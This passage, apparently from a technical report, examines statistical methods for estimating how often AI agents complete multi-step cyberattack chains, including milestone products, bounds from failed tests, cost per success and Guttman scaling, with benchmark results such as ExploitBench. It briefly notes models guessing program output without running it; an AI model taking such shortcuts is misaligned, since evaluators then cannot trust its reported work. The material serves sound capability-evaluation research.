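Under strict grading, every estimate was within seven percentage points of the measured rate, and nine of the ten measured rates fell inside the method's 97.5% intervals. This close agreement is roughly what one should expect, because strict grading counts only the listed route and resampling the agent's own runs makes each measured rate close to the corresponding factor in the product rule. Any remaining difference should be due to chance. The result confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about golden solutions, which the researchers used only when the agent could not solve a step.

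When only the final answer mattered, the method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. Its estimates averaged 44%, while the measured rates averaged 58%. On seven of the tasks, the measured rate was above the upper limit. For the marathon and Collatz tasks, it was less than two points above, which could be due to chance because a rate based on 100 runs is typically off by about four points. For the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, it was 31 and 26 points above, gaps too large to be due to chance.

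Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, even under strict grading. Evaluators need the method mostly for much rarer successes, where checking its estimates would take thousands of full runs. The size of the error is still unknown for success rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

### Why the estimates were too low

Some tasks, such as solving a crossword or fixing several unrelated bugs in a large program, allow the steps in more than one order. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks listed signing up for an online service before installing a piece of software, although the agent could have installed the software first. A run that did so would count as a failure against the list even though it succeeded in practice. One way to represent such cases is knowledge space theory, which allows a skill to have several alternative sets of prerequisites.

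An agent can also get past a step without solving it. One of the ten tasks had a subtask with 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed the earlier work could still guess correctly one time in 12. If it solves the earlier work in 30% of runs, guessing lets it continue in about another 6%.

Sometimes the agent took a route the researchers had not expected, as in one problem where it worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. In other runs the grader did not count a step the agent had solved, because the agent did not submit the answer or used the wrong syntax. Models also sometimes guessed the output of a long program instead of running it.

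These last problems arose partly because the test checked only what the agent submitted. On a cyber range, software can often check the state of the network directly, so an evaluator might avoid the problem of missed submissions. It would still be a problem if the agent completed steps in a different order or took an unforeseen route.

The method should work best on tasks that can be completed in only a few ways. The researchers give the example of setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. These steps probably have to happen in that order. The researchers expect the method to be less useful for more complex tasks, because a list of checkpoints will cover a smaller share of the ways to succeed.

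### Golden solutions or the agent's own work

The only estimate that failed even under strict grading was for the agent-script task, in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first step, and all seven solutions looked poor. The overall estimate was 0.1% when the second step started from these runs and 4.3% when it started from a golden solution. In full runs, the agent succeeded 1% of the time.

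The two estimates differ only because of the second step. The agent passed the first step about 7% of the time, so the estimates imply that it passed the second about 1% of the time when it continued from its own work and more than half the time when it continued from the human's. Testing with only one kind of prepared state would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers think the poor solutions lowered the estimate. That's plausible, but the agent may usually produce poor solutions, in which case starting from them was right. Seven runs are too few to tell. The method's interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 100 attempts at the second step as independent even though they share seven starting points.

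The true rate is uncertain too, since the measured 1% is a single success in 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the upper limit from the resampled runs, would have at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time. An agent with a true rate of 4.3% would have one or none about 7% of the time. This task alone is therefore not enough to conclude that either kind of prepared state is better. In early trials, the researchers found that golden solutions could bias results upwards or downwards.

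Resampling stops working when no run passes a step, because the agent has then produced no states from which to test the next step. The evaluator needs a golden solution to the failed step to continue. This will happen most often on the hardest chains, which also have the fewest full runs to check the estimate against.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, raise the further problem that golden states may be incompatible with each other. For example, an agent might solve the second step in a valid but unusual way, while the golden state for the third step assumes the usual way. Both success rates may be accurate, but no single run could contain both steps as tested. The paper adds that a prepared state often changes several things at once. It may repair the environment, clear the agent's history and tell the agent its current goal, and each change can affect the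 success rate differently.

### Counting an expert's help

If an agent fails every attempt at a step, the evaluator has no useful rate to multiply. Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for this case. Each time the agent is about to act, the model writes *N* possible next messages, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first message that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

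The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. The method measures this help in bits of information and counts choosing the message in place *i* as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so a choice in place *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The multiplier is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list the multipliers add up to 1, as probabilities should, and they fall slowly enough to leave some weight for messages far down the list.

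The weights are unrelated to how often the model would have made progress by itself. If nearly every message on the list would move the task forward, the agent hardly needs the expert, yet the estimate still falls by half when the expert picks the first message, because every pick counts as at least one bit. If an easy task takes ten messages and the expert picks the first one on the list each time, the estimate is one in 1,024.

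Højmark and colleagues compare the method to importance sampling, which samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for this by weighting each outcome. The correct weight is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution. For a step where almost any message works, this weight is close to 1, but expert best-of-N can never assign a weight above 1/2.

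No formula that converts a task's total bits into a probability of success can work for every task. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but barely changes the chance of success. After enough of these steps, the easy task has the same total as some hard task, so the formula has to give both the same probability.

In the researchers' test, an expert chose among 16 messages at a time and made three runs per task. The method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. In the doubling task, the agent submits 1, then repeatedly doubles the number and submits the result. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. Choosing the first message eight times would give that estimate if each choice counted as one bit, which halves the estimated rate. The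 freon task had a true rate of 58% and an estimate of 0.2%. The researchers left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

The researchers also tried having the expert count how many of the sampled messages would make progress and using that share as the success rate for the message, which worked better. This gave 98% for the doubling task and 30% for the debugging task, the latter matching the success rate of full runs under strict grading. It gave only 24% for the freon task. The method assumes that the agent never recovers from a message the expert rejects, and that the chance of later progress is the same after any acceptable message, although the expert always continues from the best one.

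If the model fails even with expert help, Phuong and colleagues use the probability that it would write a golden solution word for word. This counts only one wording of one route, so the true success rate may be many orders of magnitude higher.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the ten-task experiment with newer models. Peng and colleagues argue that benchmarks of long tasks should routinely multiply step success rates to predict overall success, then compare the prediction with full runs. None of the studies they reviewed follows the whole procedure. They also explain that such comparisons are least informative when success is rare, because a series of failed full runs fits a predicted rate close to zero whether or not the method is sound.

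Two software benchmarks come close. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on developing existing programs further. Scores were above 80% when each task started from a correct version of the program, and at most 38% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. These scores combine how much of a new feature works with how little else the agent broke, so they are not success rates and cannot be multiplied. The tasks also form a branching network, so some can proceed in parallel.

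Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the method in *ChainSWE*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 100 chains of three to five related bugs to repair. In one condition, each repair started from a program that already contained the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, the agent continued from its own repairs, with its conversation either cleared or kept. The share of bugs repaired fell from 58.9% in the first condition to 36.5% in the second with the conversation cleared. That drop overstates the problem for the milestone method, because it includes attempts made after an earlier repair had failed, and the method depends only on what happens after successes.

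In the golden condition, the agent attempted each bug in a separate run. If those runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of the step success rates, which is what the milestone method calculates. On average, the agents repaired every bug in 20.0% of chains in the golden condition and in 17.0% when they continued from their own repairs. Multiplying would have slightly overestimated success, whereas Højmark and colleagues found that it underestimated success with final-answer grading. The tests checked every repair in order, so agents could not succeed by another route, and the difference came mainly from the starting state. The three-point gap is an average over 21 combinations of model and agent set-up, 17 of which did worse from their own repairs. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model could repair more than half the bugs from golden states,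 which may have made the golden condition look somewhat easier than it would be on randomly chosen chains.

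## What failure at every checkpoint says about repeated attempts

The milestone method estimates the chance that a single full run succeeds, but an attacker can often try again. Suppose an agent has failed every test at every checkpoint. Its measured success rates are all zero, and so is their product, but a few failures per step can't show that the true chance is zero. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the chain might exceed some limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues answer this question in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026). They call a record without successes a clean sheet, and a series of attempts on the same chain a campaign. The number of attempts depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

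### What a failed attempt erases

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it can complete the chain only by passing all *k* steps in a row. Under full retention, the agent keeps every step it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. An intruder who fails to reach a second machine but still has access to the first is close to full retention. If the failure sets off an alarm and the defenders lock everything down, the intruder has to start over, which is closer to full reset.

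The budget, *B*, counts attempts at single steps rather than full runs. Under full reset, a run that fails at the third step has used three attempts.

If the agent has the same small chance *p* of passing each step, its chance of completing the chain within the budget is approximately

full reset: *Bp*ᵏ

full retention: (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!

Under full reset, an unbroken series of *k* successes can start at almost any of the *B* attempts, and each start has a chance of *p*ᵏ. Under full retention, the successes don't have to be consecutive, so there are about *B*ᵏ/*k*! ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed, and each again has a chance of *p*ᵏ.

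Suppose an attack chain has four steps, and an agent has a 0.1% chance of success at each and 100 attempts in total. Its chance of completing the chain is about one in ten billion if every failure sends it back to the first step (full reset), and about four in a million if it keeps the steps it has completed (full retention). Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

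Both approximations are for rare events. They hold as *B* grows and *p* shrinks towards zero, with *Bp*ᵏ also going to zero under full reset and *Bp* going to zero under full retention. The condition for full retention is much stricter, because *Bp* is roughly the expected number of steps the agent passes within its budget. If *p* is 10% and *B* is 50, *Bp* is 5, and the full-retention formula for a four-step chain gives 26, although a probability can't exceed 1. The actual chance is about 75%.

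### Counting the ways to finish

Many chains lie between full reset and full retention, because the agent keeps its progress at some points and loses it at others. The paper represents such a chain as a series of segments, where a failure returns the agent to the start of its current segment. A chain with full reset has a single segment, and a chain with full retention has one segment for each step.

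To use the general bound, the evaluator chooses some number *a* of the segments. If *p*ᵢ is the most the agent's chance at step *i* can be, then

P(completing the chain within *B* attempts) ≤ C(*B* − *k* + *a*, *a*) × the product of *p*ᵢ over all steps in the chosen segments,

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. In words, the risk is at most the number of possible timetables for finishing the chosen segments, multiplied by the greatest chance that any one timetable could have. Under full reset the number of timetables is *B* − *k* + 1. Under full retention, with every step chosen, it is C(*B*, *k*).

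The proof counts these timetables. Passing *k* steps takes at least *k* attempts, so at most *B* − *k* attempts are spare. For each successful campaign, the proof lists how many spare attempts the agent had used by the time it finished each of the *a* chosen segments. The numbers in a list never decrease and never exceed *B* − *k*, so there are C(*B* − *k* + *a*, *a*) possible lists. Each list fixes when the agent finished each chosen segment, and therefore during which attempts it must have passed that segment's steps without a failure. The chance of succeeding on all those attempts is at most the product of the *p*ᵢ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so adding up the chances for all the lists gives the bound.

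Suppose a chain has four steps, split into two segments of two, and the agent has six attempts in total, so two are spare. The agent might have used none, one or two of the spare attempts by the end of the first segment, and at least as many by the end of the second. This gives six possible lists of the spare attempts used by the end of each segment. If the agent's chance at each step is at most 10%, its chance of completing the chain is at most 6 × 0.1⁴, or 0.06%.

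The formula treats steps outside the chosen segments as if the agent were certain to pass them, so the evaluator does not have to test them. Leaving out a short segment can be sensible because, with a large enough budget of attempts, the agent will almost always get through it. An agent with a chance *p* at each step needs roughly 1/*p* attempts to complete a one-step segment, but roughly 1/*p*³ to complete a three-step segment. For rare risks, where each segment is either almost certain or very unlikely to be completed within the budget, the researchers prove that the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the steps of the unlikely segments and gives almost none to the others. The evaluator has to choose the segments before seeing any results, or the stated confidence no longer applies.

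The reset rule also determines how quickly the number of tests needed grows with the number of attempts. For a four-step chain and a low risk limit, covering 16 times as many attempts takes about twice as many failed tests under full reset, four times as many with two segments of two steps, and 16 times as many under full retention. To show with 97.5% confidence that a million attempts carry a risk of at most one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. Running 16 million tests isn't feasible, so when the agent keeps its progress, an evaluator can conclude little about large attempt budgets even if the agent fails every test.

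### Forty failures from 2024

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published test results for a four-step task called "Implement paper". Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at every step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to these results to estimate how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

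It begins with the success rates that could plausibly have produced 40 failures. An agent with rates *p*₁ to *p*₄ fails every test with probability

(1 − *p*₁)¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₂)¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₃)¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₄)¹⁰.

The method rules out any combination of rates that gives a chance below 2.5%, or one in 40, of failing every attempt. One step's success rate could be as high as 31% if the other three were zero, but then the agent could never finish. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, at 1 − (1/40)^(1/40), or about 8.8% each. At that rate, the agent would complete all four steps in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

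Under full reset with four steps, a budget of *B* attempts allows *B* − 3 timetables. Multiplying one in 16,600 by 166 gives just under 1%, and multiplying by 167 gives just over, so the result stays under 1% for budgets of up to 169 attempts.

The true limit is a little higher, because the bound assumes a winning series can start at any attempt, while an agent that passes the first step and fails the second has used two attempts before it can start again. At a rate of 8.8% per step, the average run lasts about 1.1 attempts, which roughly accounts for the difference. To find how far the budget could be extended, the researchers used a computer to divide the range of plausible rates into about 1.3 million small regions and calculate an upper limit on the risk in each. For 185 attempts, that limit was below 1% in every region. At 186, the risk for an agent with four equal rates exceeds 1%,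 so no larger budget can pass under this rule. If the budget is counted in full runs instead of attempts at single steps, the record covers 166 runs.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures cover only 10 attempts. The highest risk consistent with the record is about 0.8% at ten attempts and 1.2% at eleven. An agent with ten attempts can fail at most six times and still complete a four-step chain, so the record supports hardly any conclusions about an agent that can keep trying.

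Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit for this task of below one in 2,700 for a single full run, but that figure depends on their uniform prior. A confidence limit needs no prior, and it guarantees that, whatever the true rates are, the procedure will wrongly declare a campaign safe at most 2.5% of the time. One in 2,700 and one in 16,600 are therefore different kinds of limit and do not conflict.

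In the paper's calculations for other cases, the budgets change sharply with the amount of testing. The figures below are for 97.5% confidence, and those for full reset use the simple bound.

| Steps | Failed tests per step | Risk limit | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
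| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the tests from ten to 20 per step increases the budget 14-fold under full reset but slightly less than doubles it under full retention. With six steps, 60 failed tests appear to make more than 200,000 attempts safe under full reset. This large figure comes from multiplying six small numbers, so it's only as reliable as the reasons for multiplying them.

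### Why an average success rate is not enough

The bound holds only if the agent can't reach the goal without passing every step in order, and if a failure erases as much progress as the evaluator assumed. Højmark and colleagues found that routes the evaluator hadn't listed can make estimates from separate steps too low, so these conditions are hard to meet in practice.

The bound also requires that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next step is no higher than it was in the tests. Within that limit, the agent can remember earlier attempts, change its approach, act at random, take advice from a user or get worse. But if it learns from its failures and becomes more likely to pass a step than it was in the tests, the bound no longer holds.

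A limit on the average rate would not be enough, because a shared cause can make an agent pass both steps of a chain with probability *r* and otherwise fail both. The average rate at the second step is then *r*, but the rate after a success at the first step is 100%. For two attempts under full retention, the model puts the risk at no more than *r*², while the true risk is *r*.

The same thing could undermine the reanalysis. If a single cause determined the outcome of all four steps, and varied independently across the 40 tests, an agent with *r* = 8.8% would have a 2.5% chance of failing every test. It would complete the chain in 8.8% of campaigns, roughly 1,500 times as often as the one in 16,600 calculated above.

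Engineers who test safety software have met this problem from the other side. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, consider systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where it may be practical to test only one part at a time. Some of these systems have backups and fail only if every part fails. An attack chain has the same structure with success in place of failure, since the agent completes it only by passing every step. If the parts pass all *N* of their tests between them, and nobody assumes anything about whether the parts tend to fail together, the highest failure rate compatible with the record is

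1 − *α*^(1/*N*),

where *α* is the accepted chance of error. This is the same limit that *N* tests of the whole system would have given. For 40 tests and an *α* of 2.5%, it is 8.8%.

Without the condition on every history, 40 failed tests of separate steps are no stronger evidence than 40 failed full runs. The whole difference between 8.8% and one in 16,600 comes from that condition, which no result in the record supports. Only experiments with full chains can measure how strongly an agent's successes at different steps are correlated.

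### The assumption the tests do not check

Even if the condition holds among the tests, a conclusion about a real campaign still depends on the transport assumption, which no number of failed tests can confirm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues write that they worry most about people using the results as unconditional claims of safety. They present the budgets of 169, 185 and 10 as conditional calculations, not findings about the Gemini models.

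Tests of reactor software rely on a similar assumption. Bishop and Povyakalo cite an international safety standard that requires test cases to occur as often as they would in operation. Engineers can work towards this by listing events that could require a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and estimating how often each occurs. The software also normally resets after a shutdown, so it starts from the same state each time. For the Sizewell B power station in England, 5,000 simulated emergencies supported a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies, at 99% confidence.

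If an agent fails every test of the first step, it has never reached the later steps by its own work, so the evaluator has no real examples to compare with the prepared states. Repeated attempts also don't start from a fixed condition, because each one may change the agent's memory and the network.

The agent might also have more resources in a real attack than in the tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint investigation with Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Ten failures at the smaller limit therefore do not set an upper bound on an agent's success rate at the larger one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing with as many tokens as a determined attacker would plausibly use.

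### Reporting rare success as a cost

Once an agent succeeds occasionally, evaluators can report how much an attacker would have to spend. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article from December 2025, proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs.

In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so each success cost $224 when failed runs are included. In a harder challenge, the success rate was higher, at 4.16%, but runs cost $40.18 on average, which brought the cost per success to $965. The successful runs alone cost only $2.87 and $7.15, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. Reporting only the cost of a successful run would therefore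 leave out nearly all of the expense.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when this cost is manageable. This is reasonable for an attacker who has many possible targets and loses little from a failed attempt. It applies poorly to an attack on one well-defended organisation, where a single failure might alert the defenders or close the route permanently. Irregular makes the same distinction. Each run also started from scratch, so an attacker who could keep some progress between runs might pay less.

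The result is an average, so an attacker could spend that much and still fail. If the runs are independent and the success rate stays at 1.7%, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs about 175 runs, or roughly $670. Retries may also succeed less often than this assumes. *The Retry Tax* (2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half have a 10% rate. After one attempt at each, nine in ten of the unsolved tasks are hard ones, so the success rate falls from 50% on the first attempt to 18% on the second. In repeated benchmark runs, the average cost per completed task was $0.70 with one attempt and $1.32 with up to four.

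The limit on each run also affects the cost. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit rises, cost per success first falls because more runs reach the goal, then rises because failing runs go on for longer. They suggest calculating it at several limits and finding the lowest cost, since a badly chosen limit makes an attack look more expensive than it needs to be. Prices also change over time, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts next to dollar amounts. It gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year.

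The measure is undefined, not zero, for an agent that never succeeds, as *AIChipBench* (2026) specifies when it uses the same ratio for AI-designed computer chips. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, including money spent on helping the model, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

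## Guttman scaling: when passing a harder step implies passing the easier ones

Many agents pass some steps of an attack chain and fail others, and it may matter which ones they pass. An agent that can do the hardest step can presumably do the easier ones too. Guttman scaling, which sociologists developed for questionnaires, tests this kind of assumption using response patterns. A response pattern is one test-taker's list of passes and failures (or yeses and noes) over a set of items.

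### A score that determines every answer

A well-known example is sociologist Emory Bogardus's social distance scale, which asks how close a relationship people would accept with members of another group. One version has five yes-or-no questions about immigrants. Someone who would welcome an immigrant as their child's spouse would presumably also accept one as a neighbour. If everyone answers in this cumulative way, only the first six patterns in the table occur (1 means yes).

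| Score | In your country | In your town | In your neighbourhood | Next door | As your child's spouse | Fits the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** | 0 | **No** |

Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 response patterns, and the scale rules out 26 of them. The last row shows one of these, from a person who would accept an immigrant next door but not in the neighbourhood. If nobody gives a ruled-out pattern, a score of 3 always means yes to the first three questions and no to the other two. Louis Guttman, who published the idea in 1944, defined a perfect scale as one where the total score is enough to reproduce the whole response pattern.

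Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues (1950), in *Measurement and Prediction*, give the example of a three-question statistics test in which 80% of people answer the easiest question correctly, 40% the next and 10% the hardest. On a perfect scale, everyone who gets the hardest question right also gets the other two right, so 10% of people pass all three. Multiplying the three rates would give 3.2%. The product is too low because the same able people pass every question, much as a shared cause of failure makes the milestone method's estimate too low. However, the 10% is a share of people, not any one person's chance of passing.

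### Measuring the fit

Real answers rarely fit perfectly. Guttman measured how close they come with the coefficient of reproducibility:

reproducibility = 1 − number of errors ÷ total number of responses.

An error is a response that differs from the one predicted by the person's place on the scale. If 100 people answer five questions, there are 500 responses, and 50 errors give a coefficient of 0.90, the customary minimum. Stouffer and colleagues acknowledge that they set this minimum arbitrarily.

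The result depends partly on how one counts errors. The odd pattern in the table differs in two places from the standard pattern for a score of 3, but in only one place from the patterns for 2 and 4. According to Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, Guttman arranged people to minimise the errors, whereas some statistical software groups people by score.

Very easy and very hard items inflate the coefficient. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, its reproducibility can't be below 80%, because predicting that answer for everyone would be right 80% of the time. Suppose 100 agents attempt five steps, with pass rates of 95%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 5%. Predicting the more common result at each step would be right 92% of the time, so these steps would meet the 0.90 threshold even if their results were unrelated. Attack chains could easily produce figures like these,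 with early steps that nearly every agent passes and late steps that few pass. Stouffer and colleagues recommend using at least ten yes-or-no items, including several that 30% to 70% of people pass.

Menzel proposed another remedy in 1953, the coefficient of scalability:

scalability = 1 − number of errors ÷ maximum possible number of errors.

The maximum number of errors depends on how many people passed each item and how many items each person passed. In the example with 100 agents, it is at most 40. If the results contained 30 errors, reproducibility would be 0.94, but scalability would be no higher than 0.25. Menzel suggested a minimum scalability of about 0.60 to 0.65.

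The coefficient can be low even when the order is right. Linacre simulated test results using the Rasch model, in which the chance of passing depends on the gap between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. He found that the coefficient reaches 0.90 only when test-takers' abilities vary widely. An evaluator who compares only a few similarly capable AI models might therefore miss a real order of difficulty.

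### Allowing for chance

Guttman's perfect scale doesn't allow for chance, but an agent may pass a step in one run and fail it in the next. Robert Mokken introduced a probabilistic version in 1971. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) sets out its basic assumptions. All the items depend on a single ability, and greater ability never reduces the chance of passing any of them. Among people of equal ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another.

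Mokken's coefficient, H, compares the errors with the number one would expect if the items were unrelated:

H = 1 − observed errors ÷ expected errors.

For two steps, an error means passing the harder one and failing the easier one. Suppose 80 of 100 agents pass the easier step and 40 pass the harder. If results on the two steps were unrelated, about eight agents (20% of the 40) would pass only the harder step. If only two do, H is 0.75 (1 − 2/8). If eight do, H is zero, although reproducibility would still be 0.96 when each of these agents counts as one error. For longer tests, H is calculated from the errors summed over all pairs of items. Mokken recommended a minimum H of 0.30.

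Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen object in *The Mokken Scale* that H depends on the spread of people's abilities and on how far apart the items are in difficulty, even when the model's assumptions hold. If everyone has the same ability, H is zero however much the items differ in difficulty. An evaluator therefore can't establish a scale by testing one agent many times if its chance of passing each step stays the same from run to run.

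H can also be 1 when the items have no order of difficulty. Roskam and colleagues describe equally difficult items where each person either passes all of them or fails all of them. This could happen with AI agents if some models refused every step and the rest passed every step. The results would contain no errors, but they would not show which step was harder.

Even a high H based on varied patterns doesn't guarantee that the order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker. Step A may be harder than step B for one model and easier for another. Mokken's stricter model also assumes that the items keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, warn that real data often violate this assumption. Of the 91 recent papers they selected, 97% reported scalability coefficients, but only 22% reported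 checking whether the order was the same for everyone.

### Order of execution and order of difficulty

In a full run of an ordered chain, an agent can't get credit for step three before it completes step two. Every run therefore produces a series of passes followed by a series of failures, and reproducibility is exactly 1 regardless of which steps are hard. Such results show only the order of execution, not the order of difficulty, which ranks the steps by how hard each one is for an agent in a position to attempt it.

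Suppose an agent passes the first step of a chain in 5% of runs and passes the second step in 99% of the runs that reach it. In 10,000 full runs, about 500 complete the first step and 495 the second. The second step is far easier, but it may look slightly harder because fewer runs complete it. Starting the agent separately at each step would show the difference, assuming its success rates stayed the same.

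An order of difficulty can be tested only if agents start each step separately, because otherwise an agent that fails an early step never reaches the later ones. Each agent would contribute one pattern of passes and failures, perhaps with a step counted as passed if the agent succeeded in at least half its attempts. If nearly every agent that passed step four also passed step two, the results would support the claim that step four is harder, while many exceptions would count against it.

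Later steps are not always harder. In PentestEval, models did much better at exploit revision than at exploit generation, the stage before it. On the five-question Cybench task, GPT-4o failed only the second question, so its results do not fit a Guttman scale that ranks the questions in order of execution. They would fit if the second question were ranked hardest. But one agent's results can always be made to fit by reordering the questions, so testing an order requires results from several agents, obtained without the hints that Cybench's questions give.

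### Evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have applied Guttman or Mokken scaling to AI agents' results on the steps of an attack chain, but other tasks provide some evidence on whether models that solve hard problems also solve easier ones. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) used a consistency score, which measures how often a model that solves the harder problem of a pair also solves the easier one. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2%, so even the most consistent model sometimes solved the harder problem but failed the easier one. Interpreting this score requires knowing how often GPT-4 solved the easier problems overall. If that rate was also about 92%, solving the harder problem added no information about whether it would solve the easier one. H accounts for this by comparing the number of errors with the number expected by chance.

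The closest published data on cyberattacks come from a capability ladder, a list of achievements arranged from least to most serious. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Its ladder has 16 achievements, called flags, in five tiers that range from running the flawed code to taking control of the program. Software checks each flag separately, and an agent keeps every flag it earns during a run, even if later attempts don't earn it again.

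Each run therefore produces a response pattern, which can have gaps, unlike progress along an ordered chain. Lee and Brumley describe each tier as strictly enabling the next, but they tell the agent it can pursue a higher tier without first achieving every flag below. In one run they detail, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned flags in the third tier from the bottom before some in the second.

For each tier, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each of four of the models earned at least one flag in any of three runs.

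| Model | Lowest tier | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers fall from tier to tier, as they would on a perfect scale, but the results may still not form one. The 12 bugs on which Opus 4.7 reached the third tier may not all be among the 24 on which it reached the second. Haiku 4.5's results also show how lopsided items inflate the coefficient of reproducibility. If each bug counts as a test-taker and each tier as an item, this model's coefficient can't be below 0.97, no matter which bugs it reached each tier on.

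The scoring would complicate a Guttman analysis in other ways. One flag is enough to reach a tier, so the totals don't show whether the agent missed other flags in that tier. Combining three runs can produce a pattern that no single run had. A run ends as soon as the agent earns the top flag, so a missing lower flag may mean only that the agent had no reason to collect it. Every run starts from the beginning, so the higher tiers are never tested separately.

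Lee and Brumley also report the chance of reaching each tier given that the agent reached the one below. These figures resemble the factors in the product rule, but one is misleading. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's chance of moving from the third tier to the fourth at nearly 1, based on the 21 bugs where it reached the fourth tier or higher. But it reached the third tier on 35 bugs, so it went on to the fourth on at most 60% of them.

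The strongest models' results on this benchmark no longer show which steps are harder, because a model that passes everything fits any order of difficulty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The model might have seen the public bugs in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. Testing the ladder would require harder bugs or weaker models.

### What a good scale would leave out

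Even if a scale fits many agents tested from separate starts, it might apply only to those agents. Stouffer and colleagues describe questions about satisfaction with army life that formed a scale for men in Air Force combat units but not for men in Air Force technical schools. Similarly, a new AI model trained differently from earlier ones could pass a step that was hard for them and fail one that was easy. The steps of some chains might not fit a single order of difficulty, because they need separate skills that do not imply each other. Knowledge space theory allows for skills that are only partly ordered.

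Even for the right agents, a good scale would not give the probability of completing the chain, because it records only whether an agent passed each step, not how often it succeeds. If passing means succeeding in at least half of the attempts, an agent with a 50% success rate at each of five steps has the same perfect pattern as one with a 99% success rate. If the rates can be multiplied, the weaker agent completes the chain about 3% of the time and the stronger one about 95%. The weaker agent's chance of completing the chain is then far below its 50% success rate at the hardest step, even though on a perfect scale any agent that passes the hardest step also passes all the others.

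## Knowledge space theory: inferring untested skills from prerequisites

A Guttman scale ranks all the items in a single order, so a person's score determines which ones they can solve. Many skills can't be ordered this way. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) count 217 plausible combinations of exactly 25 topics out of 37 in beginning algebra, all of which would earn the same score.

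Knowledge space theory, which Doignon and Falmagne (1985) introduced, describes a person by the set of problems they can solve instead of by a numerical score. If everyone who can solve one problem can also solve another, the theory treats the second as a prerequisite for the first, so someone who passes the first doesn't need to be tested on the second. In principle, an evaluator could use the same reasoning to infer how an AI agent would do at untested checkpoints.

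### States and prerequisites

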